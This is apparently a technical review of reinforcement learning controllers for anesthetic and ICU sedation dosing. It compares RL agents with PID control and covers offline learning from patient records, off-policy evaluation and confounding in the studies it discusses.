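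The reward was the fraction by which e fell in one six-second step, or zero if e did not fall. Because it did not penalize rises in e, it could in principle train an agent to make the patient oscillate. An agent that holds e steady at 10 receives nothing, while one that lets e rise to 20 and brings it back to 10 receives 0.5 each time. Oscillation did not occur in tests on 30 simulated patients, whose lowest and highest BIS during maintenance averaged 66.4 and 68.3. The median absolute error (MDAPE) was 4.2 percent for BIS and 5.3 percent for blood pressure.

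Propofol lowers both measurements, so no reward could train this controller to adjust them fully independently. It would need a second drug to deepen sedation and raise blood pressure at the same time.

### Learning during treatment, with a proof

*Optimal adaptive control of drug dosing using integral reinforcement learning* (Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad, 2019) describes a controller that keeps learning while it treats the patient and has a proof of convergence. Integral RL estimates future cost from recorded data, without equations for how the drug moves between compartments.

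In a one-variable version, let x be the patient's distance from the desired state and suppose the total future cost is p·x², with p unknown. Over some interval, x falls from 10 to 6, and the controller calculates a cost of 128 from the recorded errors and doses. The cost expected at the start must equal the cost during the interval plus the cost still expected at the end. Ignoring discounting, 100p = 128 + 36p, so p is 2. The controller then calculates a better gain from p, uses it for the next interval and repeats until the gain stops changing.

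The full controller tracks six quantities instead of one: the drug in each of three compartments, the effect-site concentration, the accumulated BIS error and the target. Its version of p is a matrix with 21 distinct entries, fitted to 40 data points collected over eight minutes.

The gains provably converge to those of the best possible linear controller under four assumptions, each of which is problematic in anesthesia. The patient's response must follow linear equations, the controller must receive every drug concentration, its initial gains must already keep the patient stable, and the recorded data must vary enough to determine all 21 entries.

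The initial gains came from a model of an average patient. In the simulations, induction took about four minutes in five patients in their late fifties and six minutes in five patients in their early twenties. The first update came after eight minutes, so the controller used the average patient's gains throughout induction, when overshoot is most likely.

To satisfy the linearity assumption, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the S-shaped dose-effect curve with a straight line. The controller held the BIS calculated from that line at exactly 50, but the patient's true BIS was off by up to 5 points in the older group and 10 in the younger. The learning rule itself may not need a drug model, but it learned from drug concentrations estimated by a Kalman filter, which did need one and used an average patient's constants.

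Engineers usually meet the last assumption, persistence of excitation, by adding small random variations to the input. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not want to do this to patients, so they assumed that the ordinary infusion varied enough. They report that the algorithm diverges when the data are close to redundant. The learned gains also differed from the calculated optimum. For one older patient, the optimal weights for the drug in muscle and fat were 0.22 and 0.14, but the learned weights were both zero. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain that the learned gains also reflect how the patient's brain responds to the drug. Too little variation in the data could produce the same difference.

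*Automated multi-variable anesthesia* (2025), a University of British Columbia thesis, presents a theoretical analysis of controllers made of several learning agents. It concludes that a formulation simple enough to guarantee convergence would be too simple to describe anesthesia, so it relies on experimental validation instead.

### Training a network by the cross-entropy method

The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* includes an earlier neural-network agent for propofol by Borera and co-workers. The best-known results come from Schamberg and colleagues. Their 2020 network had the 898 weights calculated above. Every five seconds it received four inputs: the error, the target, the change in the reading over the past 30 seconds, and the forecast change in effect-site concentration over the next 30 seconds if the pump stopped. The forecast came from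 a drug model of an average patient.

Two of these inputs address weaknesses of the volunteer agent. The forecast includes the effect of earlier doses, which was not available to that agent. The target lets the network learn different maintenance rates for different depths.

The network's output was π, the probability of giving 8.35 mg of propofol in the next five seconds instead of nothing. To train it, the researchers used the cross-entropy method, which amounts to having the agent imitate its own best attempts. The program simulated the same patient 16 times. Because the agent drew its doses at random from its own probabilities, the 16 episodes differed. The program kept the best 30 percent and adjusted the weights to reduce

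loss = −Σ [a·log π + (1 − a)·log(1 − π)]

where a is 1 if the agent gave a dose and 0 if it did not. Suppose the network puts the probability of a dose at 50 percent in some state, but in the best episodes the agent gave a dose there four times out of five. The loss is smallest at 80 percent, so the update moves the probability in that direction. The program then drew a new patient. If it had mixed patients within a batch, it would have selected the easiest patients instead of the best dosing.

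Each episode lasted nearly three hours and set four targets in turn. Its score was the undiscounted sum of the absolute errors, so an overshoot three minutes after a dose counted in full, whereas the volunteer agent's discount factor had given it almost no weight. Scoring whole episodes assigns credit imprecisely, because every action in a good episode is reinforced, including the bad ones. Training ran for up to 64,000 episodes, or about 20 years of simulated anesthesia, a small fraction of what the volunteer agent had needed.

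For testing, the researchers also turned the probability into a continuous rate, so that 15 percent meant 15 percent of the pump's maximum of 100 mg/min. This version did best, with a median absolute error of 1.7 percent in 1,000 simulated patients, against 3.4 percent for a PID controller. It was off target by 5 percent or more for 6.0 percent of the time, against 12.4 percent for the PID controller. The two gave almost the same amount of propofol per case, 2,430 and 2,457 mg.

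Schamberg and colleagues also plotted the network's decisions against the error and the forecast. The boundary between giving and withholding propofol was nearly a straight line, which shifted with the recent trend. Although the network could have represented a far more complicated rule, it learned one close to what an engineer could have written down.

### How a dose penalty changes behavior

*Continuous action deep reinforcement learning for propofol dosing during general anesthesia*, by Schamberg, Badgeley and colleagues (2022), replaced the yes-or-no dose with a continuous infusion rate. In its actor-critic design, the actor network outputs a probability distribution over all infusion rates, and a second network acts as the critic. The researchers trained three versions with different rewards. According to MIT News' *Research advances technology of AI assistance for anesthesiologists*,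 one penalized every dose, one penalized only overdoses, and one had no penalty.

The agent without a penalty sometimes gave too much propofol, and the agent penalized only for overdoses sometimes gave too little. The agent penalized for every dose learned fastest and had the smallest error.

Penalizing propofol use makes the agent more accurate, even though the reward already includes accuracy. One likely reason is that the penalty is immediate, whereas an excessive dose increases the error only minutes later, when the drug reaches the brain. The agent must then learn which of many doses caused the error. Penalizing the dose directly helps it learn to avoid excessive doses faster.

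The size of the penalty matters a great deal. In the simplified patient from the PID section, each 1 mg/min lowers BIS by 5 points, and 8 mg/min holds it at 50. For illustration, the reward for each minute could be minus the absolute error, minus an invented penalty for each milligram.

| Infusion (mg/min) | BIS | Reward, penalty of 1 per mg | Reward, penalty of 6 per mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | −14 | −59 |
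| 8 | 50 | −8 | −48 |
| 4 | 70 | −24 | −44 |
| 0 | 90 | −40 | −40 |

With a penalty of 1, the best steady rate is still 8 mg/min, so the penalty discourages only propofol that does not reduce the error. With a penalty of 6, the best rate is zero, and an agent trained on that reward would let the patient wake up while earning the highest possible score. The best rate drops to zero once the penalty passes 5, because each milligram prevents 5 points of error.

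If the error were squared, even a small penalty on propofol would keep anesthesia slightly too light, because small errors become almost negligible when squared. With a penalty of 1 per mg, the best BIS in this patient would be 50.1, and with a penalty of 6 it would be 50.6. A penalty meant to reduce propofol use can therefore have no effect, introduce a small bias or leave the patient awake, depending on two lines of the program.

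The actor-critic agents had a median absolute error of 1.9 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for PID. Their spread between episodes was wider, at 1.8 percentage points compared with 1.1 for PID. In anesthesia, a lower typical error may not justify less consistent performance.

### Nine recorded operations

Schamberg's group then ran the dose-penalty agent on recordings from nine real operations and compared its recommendations with the anesthesiologists' doses. During maintenance, the recommendations mostly matched the doses, but the agent changed its recommendation as often as every five seconds, while the anesthesiologists typically waited 20 to 30 minutes between changes. According to MIT News, the researchers acknowledged that the agent was not optimized for induction and could not detect when surgery was over.

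This test is limited because the agent's recommendations had no effect on the patient. If the agent had recommended a fifth less propofol throughout, the recorded EEG would still have shown a patient kept asleep by the anesthesiologist's full dose. In a real closed loop, the lower dose would have lightened the patient's anesthesia, and the agent would have had to respond. The recordings can therefore be used to identify absurd recommendations, but not to determine whether the agent would keep a patient at the target.

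In 2020 Schamberg and colleagues suggested that a first clinical study could use the agent as an adviser. Veeva's *AI assisted blood pressure control during anesthesia* lists a trial with that design, in which an RL system displays recommended doses of propofol and remifentanil and the anesthesiologist makes every decision.

### Controlling propofol and remifentanil together

Most recent work has moved from one drug to two. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Personalized Automated Anesthesia Control*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, trains one agent to set continuous rates for both drugs. The reward combines depth of hypnosis, stable circulation and drug use.

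The agent uses an actor-critic algorithm called TD3. Critics tend to overestimate the value of doses the agent has rarely tried, and the actor then learns to prefer those doses. To counter this, TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. If the estimates for a high dose are −10 and −14, TD3 uses −14. It also updates the actor less often than the critics, so that the critics' estimates have time to settle before the actor learns from them.

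The network uses demographic data to adjust how it processes a patient's physiological signals, so two patients with identical signals can receive different doses. For each internal feature, it calculates two numbers from the demographics, then multiplies the feature by the first and adds the second.

The value of this depends on how much demographics reveal, and they revealed little in the British Columbia children. The workshop agent was trained and tested on a simulator that Merlo, Trovo and Metelli (2025) describe in *AReS*. The simulator models the median response to four drugs, variation between individuals, and disturbances. An analysis of the trained agent suggested that it used its inputs in ways consistent with the simulator's equations, which is good evidence that it had learned the simulator but no evidence that real patients follow the same equations.

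Another approach gives each drug its own agent. *Value decomposition based multi agent learning for anesthetics*, published in 2026, uses one agent for propofol and one for remifentanil. The agents share a goal, so the algorithm must estimate how much each contributed to the result. The simplest way is to assume the value of a pair of doses is the sum of two values, one for each drug. With ten possible doses of each, the agents then learn 20 values instead of 100.

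A sum can't represent some of the most important cases. Suppose BIS is slightly high, and raising either drug would correct it, but raising both would overshoot:

| | Hold remifentanil | Raise remifentanil |
|---|---|---|
| Hold propofol | −10 | −2 |
| Raise propofol | −2 | −10 |

The best approximation by a sum gives all four combinations a value of −6. This gives neither agent a basis for choosing whether to act, and if both act, the patient gets too much. The right dose of one of these two drugs often depends on the dose of the other. The paper tries several decomposition methods, and its preprint, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025), cites the simple sum and newer methods that relax the restriction to a sum. *Multi-Agent Learning for Precise and Collaborative Control of Anesthetics in TIVA*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, also uses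 several cooperating agents and aims specifically to capture the interaction between the drugs.

### Does RL outperform PID?

Several of these papers report that RL controlled simulated patients better than a conventional controller did. The size of the advantage varies with the conventional controller used for comparison.

| Study | Competitor | Measure | RL | Competitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
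| Moore and colleagues, 2011 | PID with a steady bias | MDAPE (%) | 3.75 | 8.6 |
| Lowery and Faisal, 2013 | On-off control | Root-mean-square error | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Schamberg and colleagues, 2020 | PID tuned on one patient | MDAPE (%) | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Schamberg and colleagues, 2022 | PID | MDAPE (%) | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Personalized Automated Anesthesia Control*, 2025 | PID tuned by a genetic algorithm, on a narrower task | Overall performance | Comparable | Comparable |

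In their 2020 comparison of a PID controller with an RL agent, Schamberg and colleagues tuned the PID controller on a single average patient, using the 1942 Ziegler-Nichols method. In this method, the engineer raises the proportional gain until the loop oscillates steadily, then calculates all three gains from that value and the period of the oscillation. Among the test patients, the slope halfway down the dose-effect curve ranged from 0.4 to 2.25 times the average patient's. The RL agent had trained on that entire range.

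The resulting gains were also very high. The proportional term gave about 9 mg/min of propofol for each point of error on a 100-point scale, whereas the final British Columbia controller would give a 70 kg patient about 0.8 mg/min per point.

At such a gain, noise alone can disrupt the dosing. The proportional term turns the simulated monitor's noise level of 1.7 points into swings of about 16 mg/min. The average maintenance rate was only 14 mg/min, so the calculated rate must often have fallen below zero, where the pump can only stop. The safeguard against windup would then have ignored some of the readings that would lower the rate, while counting those that would raise it. This would leave patients slightly too deep, and Schamberg and colleagues report that nearly all of the PID controller's inaccuracy was a steady bias in that direction. Much of the difference between 1.7 and 3.4 percent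 may therefore come from the tuning. Schamberg and colleagues acknowledge that another method might have improved the PID results, although they consider it an advantage of RL that it can train directly on varied patients.

PID controllers can also be tuned on varied patients. *Optimized PID control of propofol and remifentanil coadministration for general anesthesia* (2019) describes a controller tuned by an automatic search over a set of patients and a wide range of ratios between the two drugs, with separate gains for induction and maintenance. Such a controller would be a more suitable baseline for RL. The workshop study came closest to using one and found no clear advantage for RL, although its RL agent had the harder task.

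In the 2020 study, the PID controller received only the error, and Schamberg and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to its richer inputs. One of those inputs, the forecast of the effect-site concentration, comes from a conventional drug model, and a model-predictive controller would use the same information. Because the network learned a nearly linear rule, a PID controller with an added forecast term might have done about as well. No such comparison is known, so nobody can yet separate the benefit of learning from that of the forecast.

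### Patients from the same equations

The 2020 study tested its controller on new simulated patients, but generated them from the same equations and parameter ranges as the training patients. A patient's age, height and weight fully determined how the drug spread through the body, although this differs among real patients of the same age and size. For patients of the same age, height and weight, the simulation varied only the lag to the effect site and the two constants of the S-shaped curve.

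A harder test would train the agent on one published drug model and test it on another, or on models fitted to recordings of individual patients. The British Columbia designers did a similar test of their PID controller on models of new children, and they could calculate how much margin it lost. Schamberg and colleagues' comparison of methods lists well-established tests of stability and robustness for PID and classical model-based control, but "no formal analysis" for deep RL, so the only way to find out how much variation between patients a network tolerates is to simulate more patients.

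The 2020 simulation also did not include surgery. It had no incision, electrical interference, lost signal or separate monitor delay, and each patient's response stayed the same throughout. Its noise of 1.7 points was little more than half the 3 points that researchers often assume. Most of the difficulty came from changes of target, which suit an agent that is given the target and a forecast. During an operation, the target may hardly change, and the controller mainly has to handle disturbances it cannot predict. The volunteer agent's simulated tests included random disturbances, so in this respect the newer agent passed an easier test.

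Newer simulators such as AReS include surgical disturbances and blood pressure, but their simulated blood pressure may be less reliable than their simulated BIS. *Disturbance Modelling and Identification*, part of the documentation for another simulator, Python Anesthesia Simulator, compares simulated and recorded blood pressure for 54 surgical patients, using the propofol and remifentanil doses they had received. The difference was large, and the developers suggest that surgical stimulation, other drugs and differences between patient populations could explain it. An agent rewarded for stable blood pressure in such a simulator would learn to compensate for the simulator's errors as well as for changes in the patient's blood pressure, and testing it in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

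## Learning dosing policies from patient records, 2021 to 2026

Hospitals hold detailed records of how patients responded to doses, and offline RL learns a policy from such records alone. Each entry supplies the patient's state, the dose, the next state, and a reward that researchers calculate from the result. The method exposes no patient to an agent's trial doses and needs no equations for how an average person handles propofol. The records also reflect incisions, blood loss and other drugs, which simulators leave out or reproduce badly. But the agent can never try a dose and observe what happens.

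### Doses that no clinician gave

An invented row of a Q-table shows why this matters. The patient's anesthesia is slightly too light, the reward is the negative of the BIS error, and every estimate started at zero.

| Infusion (mg/min) | Times in the records | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | −45 | −45 |
| 10 | 120 | −30 | −30 |
| 15 | 25 | −36 | −36 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | −150 |

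The policy chooses 40 mg/min because that rate has the highest estimate, even though no clinician used it in this state. In a simulator, the agent would try 40 mg/min, BIS would drop sharply, and the estimate would fall. In offline training, the estimate stays at zero because the records contain no outcomes for that rate in this state.

The error also spreads to earlier states, because Q-learning values a dose partly by the highest estimate in the state that follows. Suppose a recorded dose in an earlier state received a reward of −6 and led to this state, with γ at 0.9. The dose's value should be −6 + 0.9·(−30) = −33, but the false zero raises it to −6, so a dose that leads to the error also looks better than it is.

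Starting every estimate at a large negative number would fix this table, but a neural network has no separate entry for each dose. Its estimate for an untried dose depends on the doses it trained on. If the records contained only 5 and 10 mg/min, a straight line through those two estimates would give 40 mg/min a return of +60, which is impossible when no reward is above zero. A network's estimates can be too high or too low, but a policy that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high.

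### Holding the policy near recorded practice

In *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023) addressed this fault with an algorithm that restrains both the critic's estimates and the actor's choice of dose. They used records from West China Hospital in Chengdu.

For the critic, they used an existing method called conservative Q-learning, which adds a term to the usual training loss:

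α·[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded dose)]

The sum includes every possible dose, and the dose with the highest estimate contributes the most. Suppose two recorded doses have estimates of −2 and −1, and an untried dose has an estimate of 0. If the clinician gave the dose with the estimate of −1, the bracket equals 1.41. Lowering the untried dose's estimate to −3 reduces the bracket to 0.41. Training therefore lowers high estimates for doses absent from the records, and α sets how strongly.

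For the actor, Cai and colleagues trained two more networks on the records. One predicts the patient's next state after a given dose. The other works backward and infers, from two successive states, which dose an anesthesiologist probably gave. If the agent proposes a common dose, the backward network should recover roughly the same number. If the agent proposes 40 mg/min and the backward network infers 12, the proposal does not resemble recorded practice. In simplified form, the actor maximizes

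Q(s, dose) + β·(randomness of the policy) − (mismatch with recorded practice)

Cai and colleagues thought that comparing the two doses directly might be too strict, so they compared the networks' internal representations instead.

A policy constrained to stay close to past practice can improve on clinicians only by choosing better among the treatments they already use. Loosening the constraint lets the policy choose untried doses again, while tightening it makes the policy copy clinicians' decisions, including their mistakes. Staying close to past practice also doesn't guarantee that a dose is safe for a particular patient. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) therefore combines a limit on unfamiliar treatment with a separate safety cost based on medical knowledge.

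The Chengdu team began with 6,303 neurosurgical operations and kept 1,293, each with one set of readings per minute. The agent received 19 inputs, including age, weight, blood pressure and the dose of the opioid sufentanil, but no BIS or other EEG index. The table compares some of the policies. The returns shown are predictions from another network trained on the hospital's records, because no patients received the agents' doses.

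| Policy | Predicted return | Average difference from the recorded dose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologists | 59.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary actor-critic RL | 43.3 | 78.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 66.6 | 8.9 |
| Policy Constraint Q-Learning | 73.1 | 7.9 |

The ordinary algorithm did badly on both measures, as the Q-table example would suggest. Adding the policy constraint to conservative Q-learning brought a smaller improvement. The final policy averaged 3.72 mg/kg of propofol per hour, compared with 3.92 for the anesthesiologists. Cai and colleagues point out that two experienced anesthesiologists may differ by 1 mg/kg per hour on the same case.

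The reward makes the predicted returns hard to interpret. The agent received +1 for a mean arterial pressure within 15 percent of the target, +0.5 for one within 30 percent and −1 for anything further away. It would receive +1 even if the patient woke up during surgery, provided their blood pressure stayed steady. The target was the patient's own average pressure over the whole operation, which nobody can know until the operation ends. The agent was given this average as an input, so its recommendations used information from the future.

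Cai and colleagues also included a small penalty on dose, which they wanted to apply mainly when the pressure was near the target. But their formula multiplies the dose by the relative pressure error, so the penalty is zero at the target and grows as the pressure moves away from it.

### Practicing on a model built from records

Researchers can also use records to build a patient model for an RL agent to practice on. Instead of using pharmacological equations, the model learns to predict the patient's next state from the current state and the dose.

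Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on patient records to set hourly doses of propofol and fentanyl in intensive care. They report using 1,757 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Massachusetts hospital, but their counts of women and men add up to 2,107. All the patients survived, so the agent had no examples of treatment that ended in death. The goals were a sedation score of 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale, where 1 means unarousable and 7 means dangerously agitated, and a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 85 mmHg.

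For 351 patients held back for testing, sedation was outside the target range 9 percent of the time under the agent and 17 percent under the clinicians. For blood pressure, the figures were 18 and 45 percent. The agent's results depended on a neural network's predictions of how patients would respond, while the clinicians' results came from real patients. The sedation score had a standard deviation of 1.04 under the clinicians and 0.07 under the agent. The clinicians' average score, 3.47, was already in the target range, so a network that predicted nearly the same score for everyone could produce the improvement in sedation whatever the agent did.

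The predicted sedation is hard to reconcile with the doses, which also raises doubts about the network. The agent gave less than half as much propofol as the clinicians and only slightly more fentanyl, yet the predicted sedation was a little deeper. The agent also hardly planned ahead, because its discount factor of 0.001 made a reward an hour later count for a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Eghbali and colleagues chose this value because it performed best on their validation data.

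*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* describes a controller with one agent for propofol and another for remifentanil. The agents trained on a simulated patient, a random forest that took 15 inputs, including BIS, vital signs and estimated drug concentrations, and predicted nine of them 30 seconds ahead. A random forest averages the predictions of a collection of decision trees, each of which uses yes-or-no questions about the patient's current condition to find similar recorded cases and returns their average outcome. The recordings came from VitalDB, a public database from Seoul, and covered 550 general and 459 thoracic operations.

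In general surgery, the random forest's error in predicting BIS was about one-seventh that of a pharmacological model. But BIS usually changes little in 30 seconds, so a short forecast is fairly easy. A simulated operation links hundreds of these forecasts, each starting from the previous one, so small errors can accumulate. A random forest also cannot predict an outcome more extreme than those in its training records. For a dose far above the largest in those records, it would predict much the same effect as for the largest, so an agent could not learn from it how dangerous such a dose is.

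The designers compared seven methods of dividing credit between the two agents. They trained the agents twice with each method, once by practice on the forest and once directly from the records. The direct training used ordinary Q-learning updates, without a penalty on untried doses. In general surgery, the average median error in BIS was 21 percent under the anesthesiologists and 8 to 14 percent under the 14 trained versions. In thoracic surgery, it was 22 percent under the anesthesiologists and 19 to 22 percent under the trained versions. The version that did worst in general surgery did best in thoracic surgery, so the rankings are a poor basis for choosing a method.

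This study also compares agents treating simulated patients with doctors treating real ones. Scoring the anesthesiologists against a BIS of exactly 50 may exaggerate their error, as it did in the earlier intensive care pilot of MPC.

### How far records explain a dose

Offline RL treats each recorded dose as a response to the recorded state, but for remifentanil, the records explain only part of what anesthesiologists do. In *How is remifentanil dosed without dedicated indicator?* (2025), Aubouin–Pairault, Alamir and colleagues trained simple models to predict whether an anesthesiologist would change the target concentration in the next minute. They used data from 290 patients in VitalDB and 541 from a hospital in Grenoble, France. The study builds on *Predicting anesthetic infusion events using machine learning* (2021), but covers decreases in the target as well as increases.

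In both hospitals, the useful predictors were arterial pressure and the current remifentanil target. Anesthesiologists tended to raise the target after one or two minutes of high or rising pressure and to lower it after five to seven minutes of low, steady or falling pressure. The selected models did not use BIS, although most closed-loop remifentanil systems do.

Given one moment just before a change and another with no change ahead, the models could tell which was which 70 to 76 percent of the time. But because changes are rare, only 2 to 7 percent of the predicted changes happened at the thresholds the researchers used to balance missed changes against false alarms. Aubouin–Pairault and colleagues concluded that such a model could not run a closed loop directly.

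Monitor data don't capture every reason for a dosing decision. An anesthesiologist may raise the opioid because the surgeon is about to cut, or leave it unchanged while busy with something else. The researchers excluded changes made in the five minutes before the first incision because these probably reflected the surgical plan. They hope to build a controller that imitates anesthesiologists, which they expect medical teams to accept more readily than one that optimizes a formula. But they acknowledge that imitation may not give the best control, because anesthesiologists' attention varies and doctors usually adjust the target concentration in small steps of 0.1 or 0.2 ng/mL.

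### Pain relief and survival in intensive care

A policy can stay close to clinical practice and still be trained toward the wrong goal. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) tested this by training two policies on the same data with different rewards. The data covered 47,144 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, nearly seven times as many as in any earlier study of this kind they found. Every hour, each policy recommended doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine, another sedative.

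The reward for a whole stay was

−wp·(average pain as a fraction of the maximum) − wm·(1 if the patient died, otherwise 0)

where deaths counted up to 30 days after discharge. One policy had wm set to zero, so only pain mattered. For the other, wm was ten times wp. With wp at 1, a patient in the worst possible pain throughout would score −1, and a pain-free patient who died would score −10.

Romero-Hernández and Camara also addressed partial observability, the missing treatment history that had limited the agent tested on volunteers. Every hour, a recurrent neural network updated a summary of each patient's measurements and doses, which the agent used to choose the next dose. The network learned what to keep in the summary by predicting the next measurements and whether the patient would die. It can provide the agent with earlier history only if that history was recorded.

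Both policies stayed close to the clinicians' doses on average, because training penalized the squared difference. Patients whose actual treatment was closer to the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (rank correlation 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1). Patients whose treatment was closer to the policy whose training also counted deaths were less likely to die (−0.32). Patients treated more like either policy also had less pain.

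The policies differed most for patients with many existing illnesses. As the number and severity of illnesses rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol than the clinicians gave, while the other policy did the opposite. Neither policy received any diagnoses, so both must have responded to signs of frailty in the other measurements.

In the experiment, changing the reward changed how the agent treated the most vulnerable patients, but the results do not establish that either policy would change how many of them survive.

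### Records cut into equal intervals

Most RL algorithms are designed for decisions at regular intervals, but clinicians act at irregular times. Researchers therefore often divide a record into equal intervals and average the doses and measurements in each. They may then pair each interval's dose with measurements from the previous interval, because the dose may already have affected those from the same interval.

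Grouping patient records into hourly intervals can reverse cause and effect. Suppose BIS averages 48 between 9:00 and 10:00, jumps to 70 at 10:10, and the anesthesiologist raises the propofol dose at 10:12. The processed record shows a larger dose given at a BIS of 48, followed by an hour in which BIS was higher. An agent could learn that propofol lightens anesthesia.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured the effect in intensive care patients receiving insulin. In more than 70 percent of cases where staff adjusted the insulin after an abnormal glucose reading, dividing the records into intervals made the adjustment appear to come before the reading. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

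Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetic patients, 18 for training and the rest for validation and testing. Decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. They trained three offline algorithms on the original record and on versions with regular intervals, then had the resulting agents treat the test patients. Every agent trained on four-hour averages did worse than the policy that generated the data. Performance was up to 60 percent lower than with the original timing.

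The usual evaluation on old records missed the damage. On the averaged data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved, but its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timing.

The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas clinicians often act because a patient has changed, so the size of the effect in hospitals is uncertain. Insulin dosing also differs from propofol dosing. But both intensive care sedation studies described above used hourly data, even though propofol acts within minutes. The operating room studies used intervals of 30 seconds or a minute, so they were much less prone to this fault.

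### Scoring a policy nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's results from data collected under another policy. Cai's and Frost's teams used fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new network to predict the return of a finished policy. The update resembles Q-learning, but uses the dose the policy would give next instead of the dose with the highest estimated return. Where the policy's doses differ from the clinicians', the network has to extrapolate, as the original critic did. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has adequately shown that these estimates match results in real patients.

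Importance weighting relies on recorded outcomes instead of a network's predictions. It gives more weight to patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the new policy would. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

(probability that the policy gives the recorded dose) / (probability that clinicians give it)

Over a long treatment, this product leaves very few usable patients. Suppose that at each hourly decision, the policy gives the dose that clinicians choose 90 percent of the time. The share of records that still match the policy is 90 percent after one decision, 8 percent after 24, and about 1 in 7 million after 150, which is about the average length of stay in hours in Eghbali's data.

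The effective sample size shows how many patients contribute to the estimate. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If one patient has a weight of 90 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.2. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024), it was 3 for a group of 2,531 patients and 8 for a second group of 274. The researchers considered these numbers too small to evaluate their policy with reasonable certainty.

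Another approach is to check whether patients did better when their clinicians happened to agree with the policy. Romero-Hernández and Camara did this, as did the team behind *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, which designed an agent to manage breathing support as patients wake from anesthesia. Outcomes were worse when clinicians' settings differed more from the agent's. That is the pattern a good policy would produce, but a useless policy can produce it too. In this invented example, the choice of dose has no effect on survival:

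| Patients | Treated as the policy recommends | Treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 5 deaths among 20 | 20 deaths among 80 |
| Robust | 4 deaths among 80 | 1 death among 20 |
| All | 9 deaths among 100 | 21 deaths among 100 |

Suppose the choice of treatment doesn't affect mortality among either frail or robust patients. Agreement with a learned policy could still appear to more than halve mortality if clinicians agree with it mostly when the patient is robust. Similar confounding may explain part or all of Romero-Hernández and Camara's result, since agreement with their survival-weighted policy fell as patients' other illnesses increased. They acknowledge the risk and call their findings preliminary. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, an RL study of herbal prescriptions, raises another possibility, that patients whose treatment agrees with the policy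 may receive better care overall.

Confounding can also affect what the agent learns. If an anesthesiologist gives extra propofol before an incision and BIS rises anyway, the record links more propofol with lighter anesthesia. The Chengdu data may show a trace of this problem. Propofol lowers blood pressure, yet the anesthesiologists' doses had a weak positive correlation with pressure (0.08), perhaps because they gave more when pressure rose. Adding more patients makes the estimate of such a correlation more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Researchers can adjust for the reasons for a dose that appear in the record, but not for unrecorded ones such as a surgeon's spoken warning.

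### Policies as advisers

These weaknesses matter less if the policy only recommends a dose. An anesthesiologist knows that an incision is coming or that an electrode has slipped, and can ignore a recommendation that doesn't take this into account. Romero-Hernández and Camara argue that such systems should be used only for decision support.

When a policy only advises the clinician, its closeness to ordinary practice is useful. Cai's policy differed from the recorded dose by about 8 percent on average, so a much larger difference would be worth a second look. The clinician may have overlooked a trend, or the patient may be unlike those in the training data. An adviser can also abstain and leave the dose to the clinician, like the agent described in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (2026).

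Learned policies can also suggest treatments worth testing. For example, the 2026 intensive care study raises the question of whether frail patients do better with less opioid and more propofol. Researchers could test this in a randomized trial of two written protocols, without having an algorithm choose doses.

Researchers in other fields have already tested offline RL policies on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found three that had tested their policies in a prospective human trial, including one on blood glucose in type 2 diabetes and one on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Two others used simulated environments, and the remaining 45 relied only on historical data.

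A recommended dose can still do harm if a busy clinician accepts it without checking, which becomes more likely when the system is usually right. A trial would therefore need to measure how often clinicians follow bad recommendations as well as good ones. Investigators could also ask clinicians why they reject a dose, which would supply some of the reasons missing from existing records.

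## Why a dosing error costs more than a lost game

RL became known for its success in games. The case for treating anesthesia differently assumes that a game-playing program can start again after a loss, practices under the exact rules, needs only computing time to practice, is scored on its real objective, and needs only a good average result. If anesthesia differs on all these points, success in a game is weak evidence that a method is fit to dose a patient.

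Medical RL researchers compare medicine with games too, usually in a sentence or two. Cai and colleagues, who trained their agent on the Chengdu records, wrote that anesthesia requires a safer algorithm than Atari video games do, because one abnormal action may endanger the patient's life. *A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence* contrasts medicine with AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing itself millions of times. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, observe that exploration in games is "fast and unconstrained", whereas in health care it is not always feasible or safe. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and some need correcting.

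### Errors that wear off and errors that last

A program that loses a game of Go can start over, but a patient can't be reset after a dosing error. Most dosing errors are still recoverable, because propofol wears off, a ventilator can take over when breathing weakens, and other drugs can raise low blood pressure. A 10-point deviation in BIS for a minute or two probably does no harm.

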